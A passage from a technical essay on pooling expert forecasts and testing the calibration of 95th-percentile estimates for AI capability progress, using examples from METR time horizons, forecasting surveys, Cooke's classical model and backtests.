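The choice of distribution family accounts for very little of these differences. Adamczewski also tried Weibull and generalized gamma curves, each with both loss functions, and the averaged curve hardly changed. This may be because most of the original fits were acceptable, though Adamczewski did not fully understand why the effect was so small.

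The pooling rule matters much more. In every case that Adamczewski plotted, the median curve gave later dates than the mean curve at the early end and earlier dates at the late end. The raw answers show the same skew. When asked for the chance that machines could do every occupation within ten years, respondents gave a mean of 6% and a median of 0%. A minority who expect rapid progress raise the mean at early dates but hardly affect the median.

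The 2048 date in the last row therefore needs caution as an early-arrival estimate, since it comes partly from adding the occupations question and partly from taking the median. On the combined curves, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%. Adamczewski had "very low" confidence that the median was an improvement, but chose it because it gives the same result whether the analyst pools probabilities or years.

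Question wording had an effect of similar size. Respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task gave a median of 20 years. Those asked for probabilities put the chance at 30% within 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years.

Other surveys pool answers differently. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) takes the median of each fitted parameter, which can produce a curve that matches no respondent's. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports the median answers, the mean answers and a forecast pooled from gamma curves, so readers can see how much the pooling rule matters.

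### Small panels and bounded curves

AI risk models rely on far fewer people than these surveys, so a badly fitting curve is less likely to be averaged out. In their ransomware study, Murray and colleagues fitted beta curves to the experts' probabilities. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they used the PERT distribution, a beta curve rescaled to run from a lower bound a to an upper bound b, with its peak at m and its mean at (a + 4m + b)/6. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* justifies this choice on the grounds that beta curves are flexible and that their bounds rule out impossible values.

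The bounds also cut off the upper tail. Suppose the fitted PERT curve for the number of attackers runs from 0 to 200 with its peak at 50. Its median is 63 and its 90th percentile is 117. A lognormal curve with the same median and 90th percentile has a similar 95th percentile (139, against 131 for the PERT curve), but its 99th percentile is 194 against 156, and its 99.9th is 281 against 176. Under the lognormal, the chance of more than 200 attackers is about 1 in 120 rather than zero.

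A bounded curve makes sense for a probability but is harder to defend for a number of attackers, because nobody knows the maximum. The AI risk models of 2025 and 2026 do not seem to report their results under several distribution families. An analyst could make this comparison without new answers from the experts by refitting the same percentiles and rerunning the simulation.

### Pooling two forecasters

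Suppose forecaster A gives a median time horizon of 10 hours and a 90th percentile of 20, forecaster B gives 40 and 200, and both distributions are lognormal. An analyst can average their percentiles, arithmetically or geometrically, or average the probabilities they assign to each value.

| Hours | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 10 | 24 | 35 |
| Forecaster B | 40 | 316 | 743 |
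| Percentiles averaged geometrically | 20 | 88 | 162 |
| Percentiles averaged arithmetically | 25 | 170 | 389 |
| Probabilities averaged | 15 | 200 | 527 |

The 95th percentile in the last row is 200 hours because A gives practically no chance of exceeding 200 hours and B gives 10%, which average to 5%. Averaging probabilities produces the lowest median and the highest 95th percentile because it keeps both forecasters' views instead of placing the pooled curve between them.

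The pooling rules differ even more at a fixed danger threshold. The chance that the horizon exceeds 500 hours is 1.1% if the analyst averages the experts' probabilities and about 0.017% if they take the geometric mean of the experts' percentiles.

With more than two experts, the analyst can also take the median curve. If four experts agree with A and one agrees with B, the median curve is A's, and its 95th percentile is 24 hours. Averaging the five experts' probabilities gives a 95th percentile of 93 hours.

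Some forecasters prefer to average the logarithms of the odds, which gives more influence to very small probabilities. In Adamczewski's example, estimates of 1% and 10% pool to 3.2% this way and to 5.5% by simple averaging. If the lower estimate falls to 0.1%, the pooled figures become 1.0% and 5.05%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for simple averaging when someone trusts both experts equally and cannot tell which is right. Averaging log odds lets one very confident expert remove most of the estimated risk, so an evaluator should do it only if there is reason to believe that expert's confidence.

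For risk models with several factors, Murray and colleagues draw every factor from the same expert in each simulated run, which amounts to averaging probabilities over whole sets of answers. Suppose one expert expects 10 attackers with 10 attempts each and another expects 100 attackers with 100 attempts each. If each run uses a single expert, half of the runs have 10,000 attempts. If each run picks an expert separately for each factor, only a quarter do, which understates the chance that the more pessimistic expert is right about both factors.

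### When the pooled curve is too narrow or too wide

Averaging percentiles can produce a range that no expert believes. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts with 90% intervals of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. The averaged interval, 5 to 6, is as narrow as the experts' own and overlaps neither. Averaging probabilities instead spreads the result between 0 and 11.

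When an analyst averages the experts' probabilities, the pooled variance equals the average of their variances plus the variance of their means, so disagreement widens the pooled distribution. When the analyst averages percentiles arithmetically, the pooled variance is at most the average of the experts' variances, however far apart their means are.

In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) compared averaging experts' percentiles with averaging their probabilities on 49 expert panels from fields such as volcanology and public health. The experts had also answered questions with known results, so Cooke could test whether the true values fell between the pooled percentiles as often as they should. The test rejected the averaged percentiles at the 5% level in 28 panels and at the 0.1% level in 15. It rejected the averaged probabilities at the 5% level in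 two panels and at the 0.1% level in one.

Averaging probabilities can produce too wide a distribution when the experts are already well calibrated and know different things. Suppose the logarithm of a time horizon is the sum of two independent quantities, each with a standard deviation of 1, and each expert knows a different one. Both experts give calibrated forecasts with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging their percentiles gives a distribution that also has a standard deviation of 1, but the difference between the truth and the centre of that distribution has a standard deviation of only 0.71. The truth therefore exceeds the pooled 95th percentile 1% of the time instead of 5%. Averaging probabilities makes the distribution wider still.

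*Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* studies forecasts of economic growth and inflation, and argues that averaging percentiles gives sharper and potentially better forecasts. Taylor and Meng describe a compromise that controls the spread of the pooled forecast by trimming some of the experts' curves before averaging. For upper-tail estimates of AI capabilities, averaging probabilities is the safer default because experts are usually overconfident.

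Averaging percentiles is appropriate for interpolation, as Cooke points out. If an expert gives one distribution for a model's horizon in six months and another for twelve months, averaging the percentiles of the two gives a reasonable distribution for nine months. Averaging the probabilities could make the nine-month forecast wider than the twelve-month one.

### Cooke's classical model

The rules so far treat all experts alike. Roger Cooke's classical model weights them by how well they answer test questions, whose true values the experts do not know but the analyst knows or will learn. Experts typically answer about ten test questions alongside the questions of interest, usually giving a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each.

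The true values should fall into the four ranges between these percentiles with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If s₁ to s₄ are the observed shares over n questions and p₁ to p₄ are the expected ones, the analyst calculates

2n × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

and finds the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large, using a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. This probability is the expert's statistical accuracy. An expert who has one true value out of ten above the 95th percentile, five between the median and the 95th, and four below the median but above the 5th scores 0.68. An expert who has four above the 95th percentile and three in each middle range scores 0.008.

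The analyst multiplies each expert's statistical accuracy by an information score, which is higher for narrower distributions. The analyst then averages the experts' probabilities, weighting each expert in proportion to this product and excluding those whose accuracy is below a cutoff. If the two experts above were equally informative and both passed the cutoff, the first would have about 80 times the weight of the second. Accuracy varies far more between experts than information does, so an expert can rarely make up for low accuracy with narrow distributions.

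Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 panels by computing the weights from 80% of the test questions and scoring the pooled forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 panels, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the methods were equally good. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 panels, and performance weights did better in 42.

Performance weighting scored higher on the product of statistical accuracy and information because its forecasts were more informative. On the held-out questions in the larger study, average statistical accuracy was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Performance weighting produced narrower forecasts that were slightly less well calibrated. That is useful to someone who needs a precise forecast, but much less useful to an evaluator whose main concern is a 95th percentile that is too low.

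Independent tests have been less favourable to performance weights. Colson and Cooke report that Robert Clemen left out one question at a time in 14 panels and found performance weights ahead in nine, a result that is not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage with 28 panels but no significant one with 40.

Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. Removing one tail from the record makes the first expert look four times as credible as the second, so the pooled forecast gives the removed tail only a 32% chance. Removing one head likewise gives that head only a 32% chance. The bias is real, but Cooke developed the classical model and helped write the studies most favourable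 to it, so an independent replication with the better method would be valuable.

Another objection is that differences between experts might be due to luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If the differences were due to luck, the real panel's average accuracy would exceed the median of the shuffled panels about half the time, but it did so in 42 of 49 panels.

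The weights can still be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues computed weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0% to 100% across the sets. In the two-forecaster example, a swing of that size would move the pooled 95th percentile between 24 and 316 hours. A smaller shift, from equal weights to 80% for A, would lower it from 200 to 93 hours.

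### Test questions about AI capabilities

Cooke and colleagues advise analysts to describe the quantity of interest as an experiment that is possible in principle but not in practice. This often brings to mind similar completed experiments whose results are unpublished. Evaluators of AI systems have many such results. A panel estimating a model's horizon beyond 30 hours could first estimate an older model's success rate on unpublished eight-hour tasks, the time contractors needed for a new task, or the gain from doubling a model's budget. The evaluator could score these answers the same day.

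Short-range forecasts are another source. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview came out near the end of the survey, so some respondents may have seen evidence that others lacked, in which case their answers aren't comparable, as answers to a test question need to be.

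Accuracy on short-range questions may also be a poor guide to accuracy on longer-range ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later. Weights based on such questions would not help in deciding which group to trust about 2030. Test questions should therefore resemble the target in difficulty and kind of extrapolation, for example by asking experts to predict a much stronger model's results from a weaker model's.

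The accuracy score also assumes that the true values are independent. Ten questions about models released in the same quarter mostly test one belief about the trend, so an expert who was wrong about the trend would miss most of them. Questions about different types of task, different periods and human performance would depend less on any single belief.

Experts are also hard to recruit. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* pointed out that few people have expertise in both AI development and a particular risk, and that elicitation is expensive. The report adds that ForecastBench, which compares the forecasts of people and AI systems, does not yet cover the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. Ten test questions with three percentiles each would add 30 numbers per expert, compared with up to 200 in each round of the ransomware study. Writing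 good questions would probably take the organisers more work than answering them would take the experts.

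## Checking whether high percentiles are calibrated

95th-percentile estimates are calibrated if results exceed about 5% of them, whether they come from experts, fitted curves or projected trends. Forecasters have published distributions for AI progress since 2021, so analysts can now compare some of them with actual results. The record is short, and most of it concerns medians.

### Coverage, the probability integral transform and the quantile score

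Coverage is the share of results that fall inside a stated range. For a 95th percentile, the range is everything up to the stated value, so coverage should be 95%. Coverage alone is easy to game, because a forecaster who answers "a million hours" to 19 questions and "one second" to the twentieth will get 95% coverage without knowing anything about AI.

The probability integral transform uses the forecaster's whole distribution by finding, for each result, the share of the forecast's probability that lay below it. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, checked his own forecasts this way in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). He had forecast the best scores that AI systems would reach by June 30, 2023 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. The results fell at his 41st and 66th percentiles, so the transform gives 0.41 and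 0.66. Over many forecasts, a calibrated forecaster's values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The values cluster at both ends if the distributions are too narrow, and near 1 if they are too low.

The quantile score judges a single percentile. If q is the value stated for percentile τ (0.95 for the 95th) and y is the result, the score is

τ × (y − q) if y is at least q

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

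Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the lowest expected score by stating the true percentile. Suppose one forecaster gives 158 hours as the 95th percentile of a model's time horizon and another gives 300 hours. If the result is 60 hours, the first scores 0.05 × 98 = 4.9 and the second scores 0.05 × 240 = 12. If the result is 300 hours, the first scores 0.95 × 142 = 134.9 and the second scores 0.

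The number of results that reach 300 hours determines which forecaster has the better average over 20 such questions. If none do, the first forecaster has the lower average, 4.9 against 12. If two do, the second has the lower average, 10.8 against 17.9. If exactly one does, both average 11.4, because one result in 20 is the 5% that a 95th percentile allows. Unlike coverage, the quantile score penalises a forecaster who always says a million hours.

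An analyst needs many results to distinguish forecasters with this score. Suppose results follow a lognormal curve and a forecaster gives the true 90th percentile as the 95th. If the analyst scores the logarithms, so that a few very long horizons don't dominate the average, this forecaster's expected score is only 8% worse than a calibrated forecaster's. If both forecasters answer the same questions, the analyst would need about 450 independent results before the difference reached two standard errors.

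### Passing overall and failing in the tail

A forecast can have correct coverage at every percentile and still give badly wrong probabilities for extreme results. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In a simplified version of it, results are spread evenly between 100 and 200. For each question, the forecaster spreads half of the probability evenly over that range, then tosses a coin to decide whether to put the other half between 0 and 100 or between 200 and 300.

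When the extra half is low, the stated 95th percentile is 190, and 10% of results exceed it. When the extra half is high, the stated 95th percentile is 290, and no results exceed it. Overall, 5% of results exceed the stated 95th percentile, which is the correct rate. But the forecaster gives a 5% chance of a result above 190 in the first case and a 55% chance in the second. The average is 30%, while the true chance is 10%. The errors in the two cases cancel out in the coverage figure but not in the probability of an extreme result.

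Average scores over the whole distribution also hide errors in the tail, because few results land there. A scoring rule is proper if the true distribution always gets the best expected score. Earlier work cited by Allen and colleagues proved that for any proper scoring rule, forecasts with the wrong kind of tail can get arbitrarily close to the best expected score. Allen and colleagues showed that using several scoring rules together doesn't solve the problem.

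One proposed check of the tail has two parts. The first compares the number of results above a high threshold with the number the forecasts implied, which is the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding the threshold. A ratio above 1 means the forecasts gave extreme results too little probability. The second applies the probability integral transform to each result above the threshold, using the forecast distribution conditional on exceeding the threshold. If the forecasts have the right tail shape, these values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

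The three curves fitted earlier to one forecaster's median of 20 hours and 90th percentile of 100 hours illustrate the second part. All three put 10% of their probability above 100 hours, so the first part can't distinguish them at that threshold. A result of 300 hours gives a transformed value of 0.95 under the Weibull curve, 0.84 under the lognormal and 0.76 under the log-logistic. If results above 100 hours kept giving values near 1 under one of the curves, that curve's tail would be too thin.

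Allen and colleagues tested the method on 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 European weather stations. They compared two statistical corrections to the raw forecasts, one assuming a logistic distribution and the other a generalized extreme value distribution. The logistic version was about 1% better on a standard score for the whole distribution, and only the tail check showed that its tails were too light for heavy rain. The generalized extreme value version passed the graphical checks, although formal tests still found some misfit at individual thresholds.

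The rainfall study had roughly 400 results above its highest threshold, whereas twenty forecasts of AI capabilities should produce about one result above the 95th percentile. An analyst of AI forecasts can do a crude version of the first part of the check by counting exceedances, but will rarely have enough of them for the second part. Allen and colleagues also suggest running the checks separately on groups of forecasts, although each split leaves fewer results to count. This would show, for example, whether a forecaster's estimates are too high for one developer and too low for another.

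### What twenty forecasts can show

Suppose an analyst has 20 independent forecasts and flags the forecaster as miscalibrated if three or more results exceed the stated 95th percentile. A calibrated forecaster would have one such result on average and would still be flagged 7.5% of the time. If results exceed the stated value 10% of the time, twice as often as they should, the forecaster is flagged in about a third of cases. If they exceed it 15% of the time, the forecaster is flagged in only about 60% of cases.

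Setting the alarm at four exceedances reduces the false-alarm rate to 1.6%, but detects a forecaster with a 15% exceedance rate only 35% of the time. More forecasts improve both rates. With 60 forecasts and an alarm at six exceedances, the false-alarm rate is 7.9% and the detection rate is 90%. For a 99th percentile, 20 forecasts are almost useless, since a calibrated forecaster has no exceedances 82% of the time, and one whose 99th percentile is really a 95th has none 36% of the time.

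A forecaster who sees three of 20 outcomes exceed the 95th percentile may want to widen future forecasts, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the true exceedance rate runs from 3% to 38%. If errors are normal on the log scale and the median is right, a true rate of 15% means the distance from the median to the 95th percentile should be 1.6 times as large. At 38% it should be 5.3 times as large, and at 3% it is already slightly too large.

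These figures assume that forecasts are independent, but forecasts about AI are not, because one unexpectedly fast year raises the results of most models and benchmarks at once. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes a series of such correlated surprises. The researcher found Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 well above expectations, which alone would have been a modest surprise. Opus 4.6 was then above expectations again, even after the researcher had adjusted for the first two models.

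Suppose the errors of any two forecasts have a correlation of 0.5. A calibrated forecaster still expects one exceedance in 20 forecasts, but has none in about 66% of such records, compared with 36% if the errors were independent. Treating three or more exceedances as a sign of miscalibration would wrongly flag a calibrated forecaster 13% of the time, and would detect a forecaster with a true exceedance rate of 15% only 38% of the time. Both a clean record and a cluster of misses are therefore weaker evidence about calibration than they seem.

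### Errors in the median and errors in the spread

Results can exceed a 95th percentile too often because the forecaster's median is too low or because the distribution is too narrow. Suppose one forecaster has the right median but a distribution half as wide as it should be, and another has the right width but a median that is too low by 0.82 standard deviations. Results exceed each forecaster's 95th percentile about 21% of the time. They fall above the first forecaster's median half the time and above the second's 79% of the time. Too many results also fall below the first forecaster's 5th percentile, while almost none fall below the second's.

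The first forecaster should widen the distribution, and the second should rethink the trend. A low median is easier to detect than a distribution that is too narrow. If an analyst flags forecasters when at least 15 of 20 independent results exceed their median, a calibrated forecaster is flagged 2% of the time and the second forecaster in the example about 79%. Surveys that publish only medians can therefore show fairly quickly that forecasters expect too little progress, but they cannot show whether their 95th percentiles are high enough.

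### The record up to 2025

In 2021 Steinhardt commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted that the best MATH score in June 2022 would be 12.7%, but it was 50.3%. The MATH and MMLU results were both above the forecasters' 90% intervals. A third result, on how well image classifiers handle images altered to fool them, was below the forecast. The intervals were narrow partly because the platform limited how wide a distribution people could enter.

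A year later, the MMLU result was again far above the Hypermind distribution. Forecasts for MATH had risen by then, in one case too far. On the public forecasting platform Metaculus, the crowd's median for June 2023 on *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was 76.3% and its 25th percentile was 70.7%, but the result was 69.6%.

Steinhardt also compared forecasts for 2024 that had nearly the same median but different upper tails. AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a median of 80% on MATH and a 95th percentile of 95%. His own median was 80.7% and his 95th percentile 97.5%. In August 2023, with a year of extra evidence, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a result above the experts' 95th percentile at about 15%, and above Steinhardt's at 7%. They put the chance of a result above the 95th percentile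 of the tournament's superforecasters at about 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU. These probabilities are themselves forecasts, so they suggest overconfidence but don't confirm it. Steinhardt attributed his wider tail to practice with calibration.

In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters put their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at only 55%. They had missed that Google's Minerva had just reached 50%. Checking the latest results before asking for a percentile would have prevented much of that error, while no choice of distribution family would have done so.

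The short-range questions have since resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the outcomes on four AI questions. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
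| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these are the chances of a result at least as good as the one that occurred, only the Olympiad result lay beyond the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and none lay beyond the experts'. But all four outcomes were on the high side. If the results were independent, all four would land in the top 20.1% of a calibrated forecaster's distribution about one time in 600, and in the top 43.5% about one time in 28. The true probabilities are much higher, because all four results depended on the same progress in language models. Medians that were too low explain the pattern better than distributions that were only too narrow.

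The same superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Their low forecasts for AI therefore did not come from general pessimism about technology.

The best data on stated intervals come from a survey of forecasts for 2025, which the AI Digest ran and Epoch AI analysed. It had 421 participants, of whom 111 to 149 gave a usable 80% interval, depending on the question. The upper end of each interval is the participant's 90th percentile.

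| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
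| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The OSWorld share may be out of date, because Epoch AI corrected the result from 66.3% after publishing. The average share across the seven questions is 77%, close to the 80% that calibrated forecasters would get. But each row compares over a hundred people's intervals with a single outcome, so the table provides at most seven independent tests. The average also doesn't show that forecasters missed in opposite directions on different questions. On revenue, the result was almost twice the median, so most of the intervals that missed probably ended too low. If nearly all of them did, the result exceeded about 42% of the participants' 90th percentiles, compared with the 10% expected from calibrated forecasters. On public concern,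 most of the intervals that missed probably started too high.

The revenue error had two sources, each accounting for a factor of about 1.4. First, the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while the actual figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Second, the median forecast implied that revenue would grow by 3.4 times, but it grew by about 4.8 times. A wider interval around the outdated starting figure would have covered the result, but so would a better starting figure and a modest allowance for fast growth.

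SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath show the opposite risk of reacting too strongly to recent progress. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25% shortly after the benchmark appeared. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30% too low before o3 and about 10% too high afterwards. The Epoch AI analyst had also expected a score clearly above 50%. On RE-Bench, some participants forecast scores above 1.82, although the survey's own information implied that the average could not go higher. An upper percentile above a known ceiling is as wrong as one that is too low, although it matters less to an evaluator worried about danger.

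### Forecasts for 2026

The survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025. The median expert forecast that the best system in 2026 would solve 14% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, and that the best score would reach 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

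That was clearly an error in the median, though it is less clear that the error was large. A commenter on the report pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The top four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. A system with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time, and the best of several such systems would do so more often. A forecast of the record score on a small test therefore needs an upper tail that allows for luck as well as progress.

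The median expert forecast for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which almost immediately looked too low. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8, with more than seven months left. That already exceeded the public's median forecast of 3 hours. The expert median implied 1.2 doublings from the starting level of 1.5 hours by December, and 1.05 had happened by May. Even if progress overtakes the experts' median early in the year, that does not show whether their 95th percentiles will hold.

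Individual forecasters have published more about their tails. On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 and her 80th about 40. The older trend, a little under two doublings a year, implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she set her median higher because recent growth might be faster. Within two months, after METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, she guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by December, if METR could still measure it.

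A lognormal curve through her January median and 80th percentile has a 99th percentile of just under 100 hours, so her new central guess was beyond the 99th percentile of her January forecast. That forecast put very little probability on a change in the growth rate, although she had mentioned this possibility when she set the median.

In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra scored ten other forecasts from the same January post. She had given AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. As of August 13, she judged that AI systems had completed or probably completed three of the first five, including finishing a Pokémon game. Planning a child's birthday party and making a coherent four-minute video remained open. Of the harder five, only writing a publishable mathematics paper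 was arguably done, and planning a wedding was far off.

She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But if her forecasts were calibrated, about four of the first group and one of the second should be done by December 31, and the August tally is compatible with that. Scoring before the deadline also biases reviews towards finding underestimates, because AI systems can meet a milestone at any time, but no one can be sure they will miss it until the year ends. The 2026 results above share this bias.

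Cotra's record for 2025 was more mixed. She came third among the AI Digest survey's 421 participants, but in an earlier post on Planned Obsolescence she judged her benchmark forecasts somewhat too high and her revenue forecast much too low. The sceptic Gary Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. He didn't state a probability for "high confidence", so we can't tell whether those predictions were well calibrated.

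ForecastBench may provide a larger record of percentile forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists questions about quantiles among the additions planned for autumn 2026.

### Backtesting a projection method

An analyst who uses a formula instead of a forecaster's judgement can test the formula on past data. In a backtest, the analyst applies it to only the data available at an earlier date, projects forward, and compares the projected percentiles with what happened. Repeating this from several dates shows how often outcomes exceeded those percentiles. Cross-validation of success curves also tests predictions on data left out of the fit, but a backtest leaves out all data after the starting date.

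In February 2025, METR's data showed horizons doubling about every seven months, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about one hour. Projecting from there gives a median of 3.3 hours for February 2026. With the spread used earlier for one-year projections, 1.07 doublings, the 95th percentile is about 11 hours. Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours, near the 96th percentile and so slightly above that bound. The common-slope curve instead gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 8 hours 20 minutes, which is near the 90th percentile and within the bound.

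The test is also too generous. The spread of 1.07 doublings includes a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings a year for the growth rate, chosen after METR had found much faster growth since 2024. An analyst in February 2025, looking back on years of fairly steady growth, might have used 0.3. The 95th percentile would then have been about 8 hours, and METR's figure of 12 hours would have fallen near the 99th percentile. A fair backtest has to fix both the method's assumptions and its data at the starting date.

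The AI Futures Project ran into this problem when it graded its own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory the group originally graphed, which contained an error. The group's newer model would have given a figure between the two. The forecast was therefore either on track or about 50% too fast, depending on which version the analyst scores. Readers at the time could have relied only on the published graph.

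Simple methods can do well in backtests for reasons that will not last. For example, a rule that extends the current trend will look accurate over any period in which the trend holds. In the persuasion tournament, individual forecasters beat neither this kind of rule nor one that assumed no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Using the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat trend extrapolation.

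METR's record goes back to 2019, so it contains only about seven separate one-year periods and three two-year periods. Starting a new backtest every month would produce many more projections, but they would overlap and fail together. Even if the seven one-year tests were independent, a method whose stated 95th percentile is really its 85th would pass all seven 32% of the time.

When the trend changes, past forecast errors are no longer a reliable guide to future ones. Backtests that end before growth sped up would have supported a seven-month doubling time with a narrow range around it. Refitting the method to data since 2024 gives a doubling time near three months, and the refitted method will match those years well because it was fitted to them. Neither test shows how likely another change is, because the record contains about one such change, and its date depends on where the analyst splits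 the data. The analyst has to judge the probability of a further acceleration or slowdown, and that probability largely determines the 95th percentile for forecasts of two years or more.
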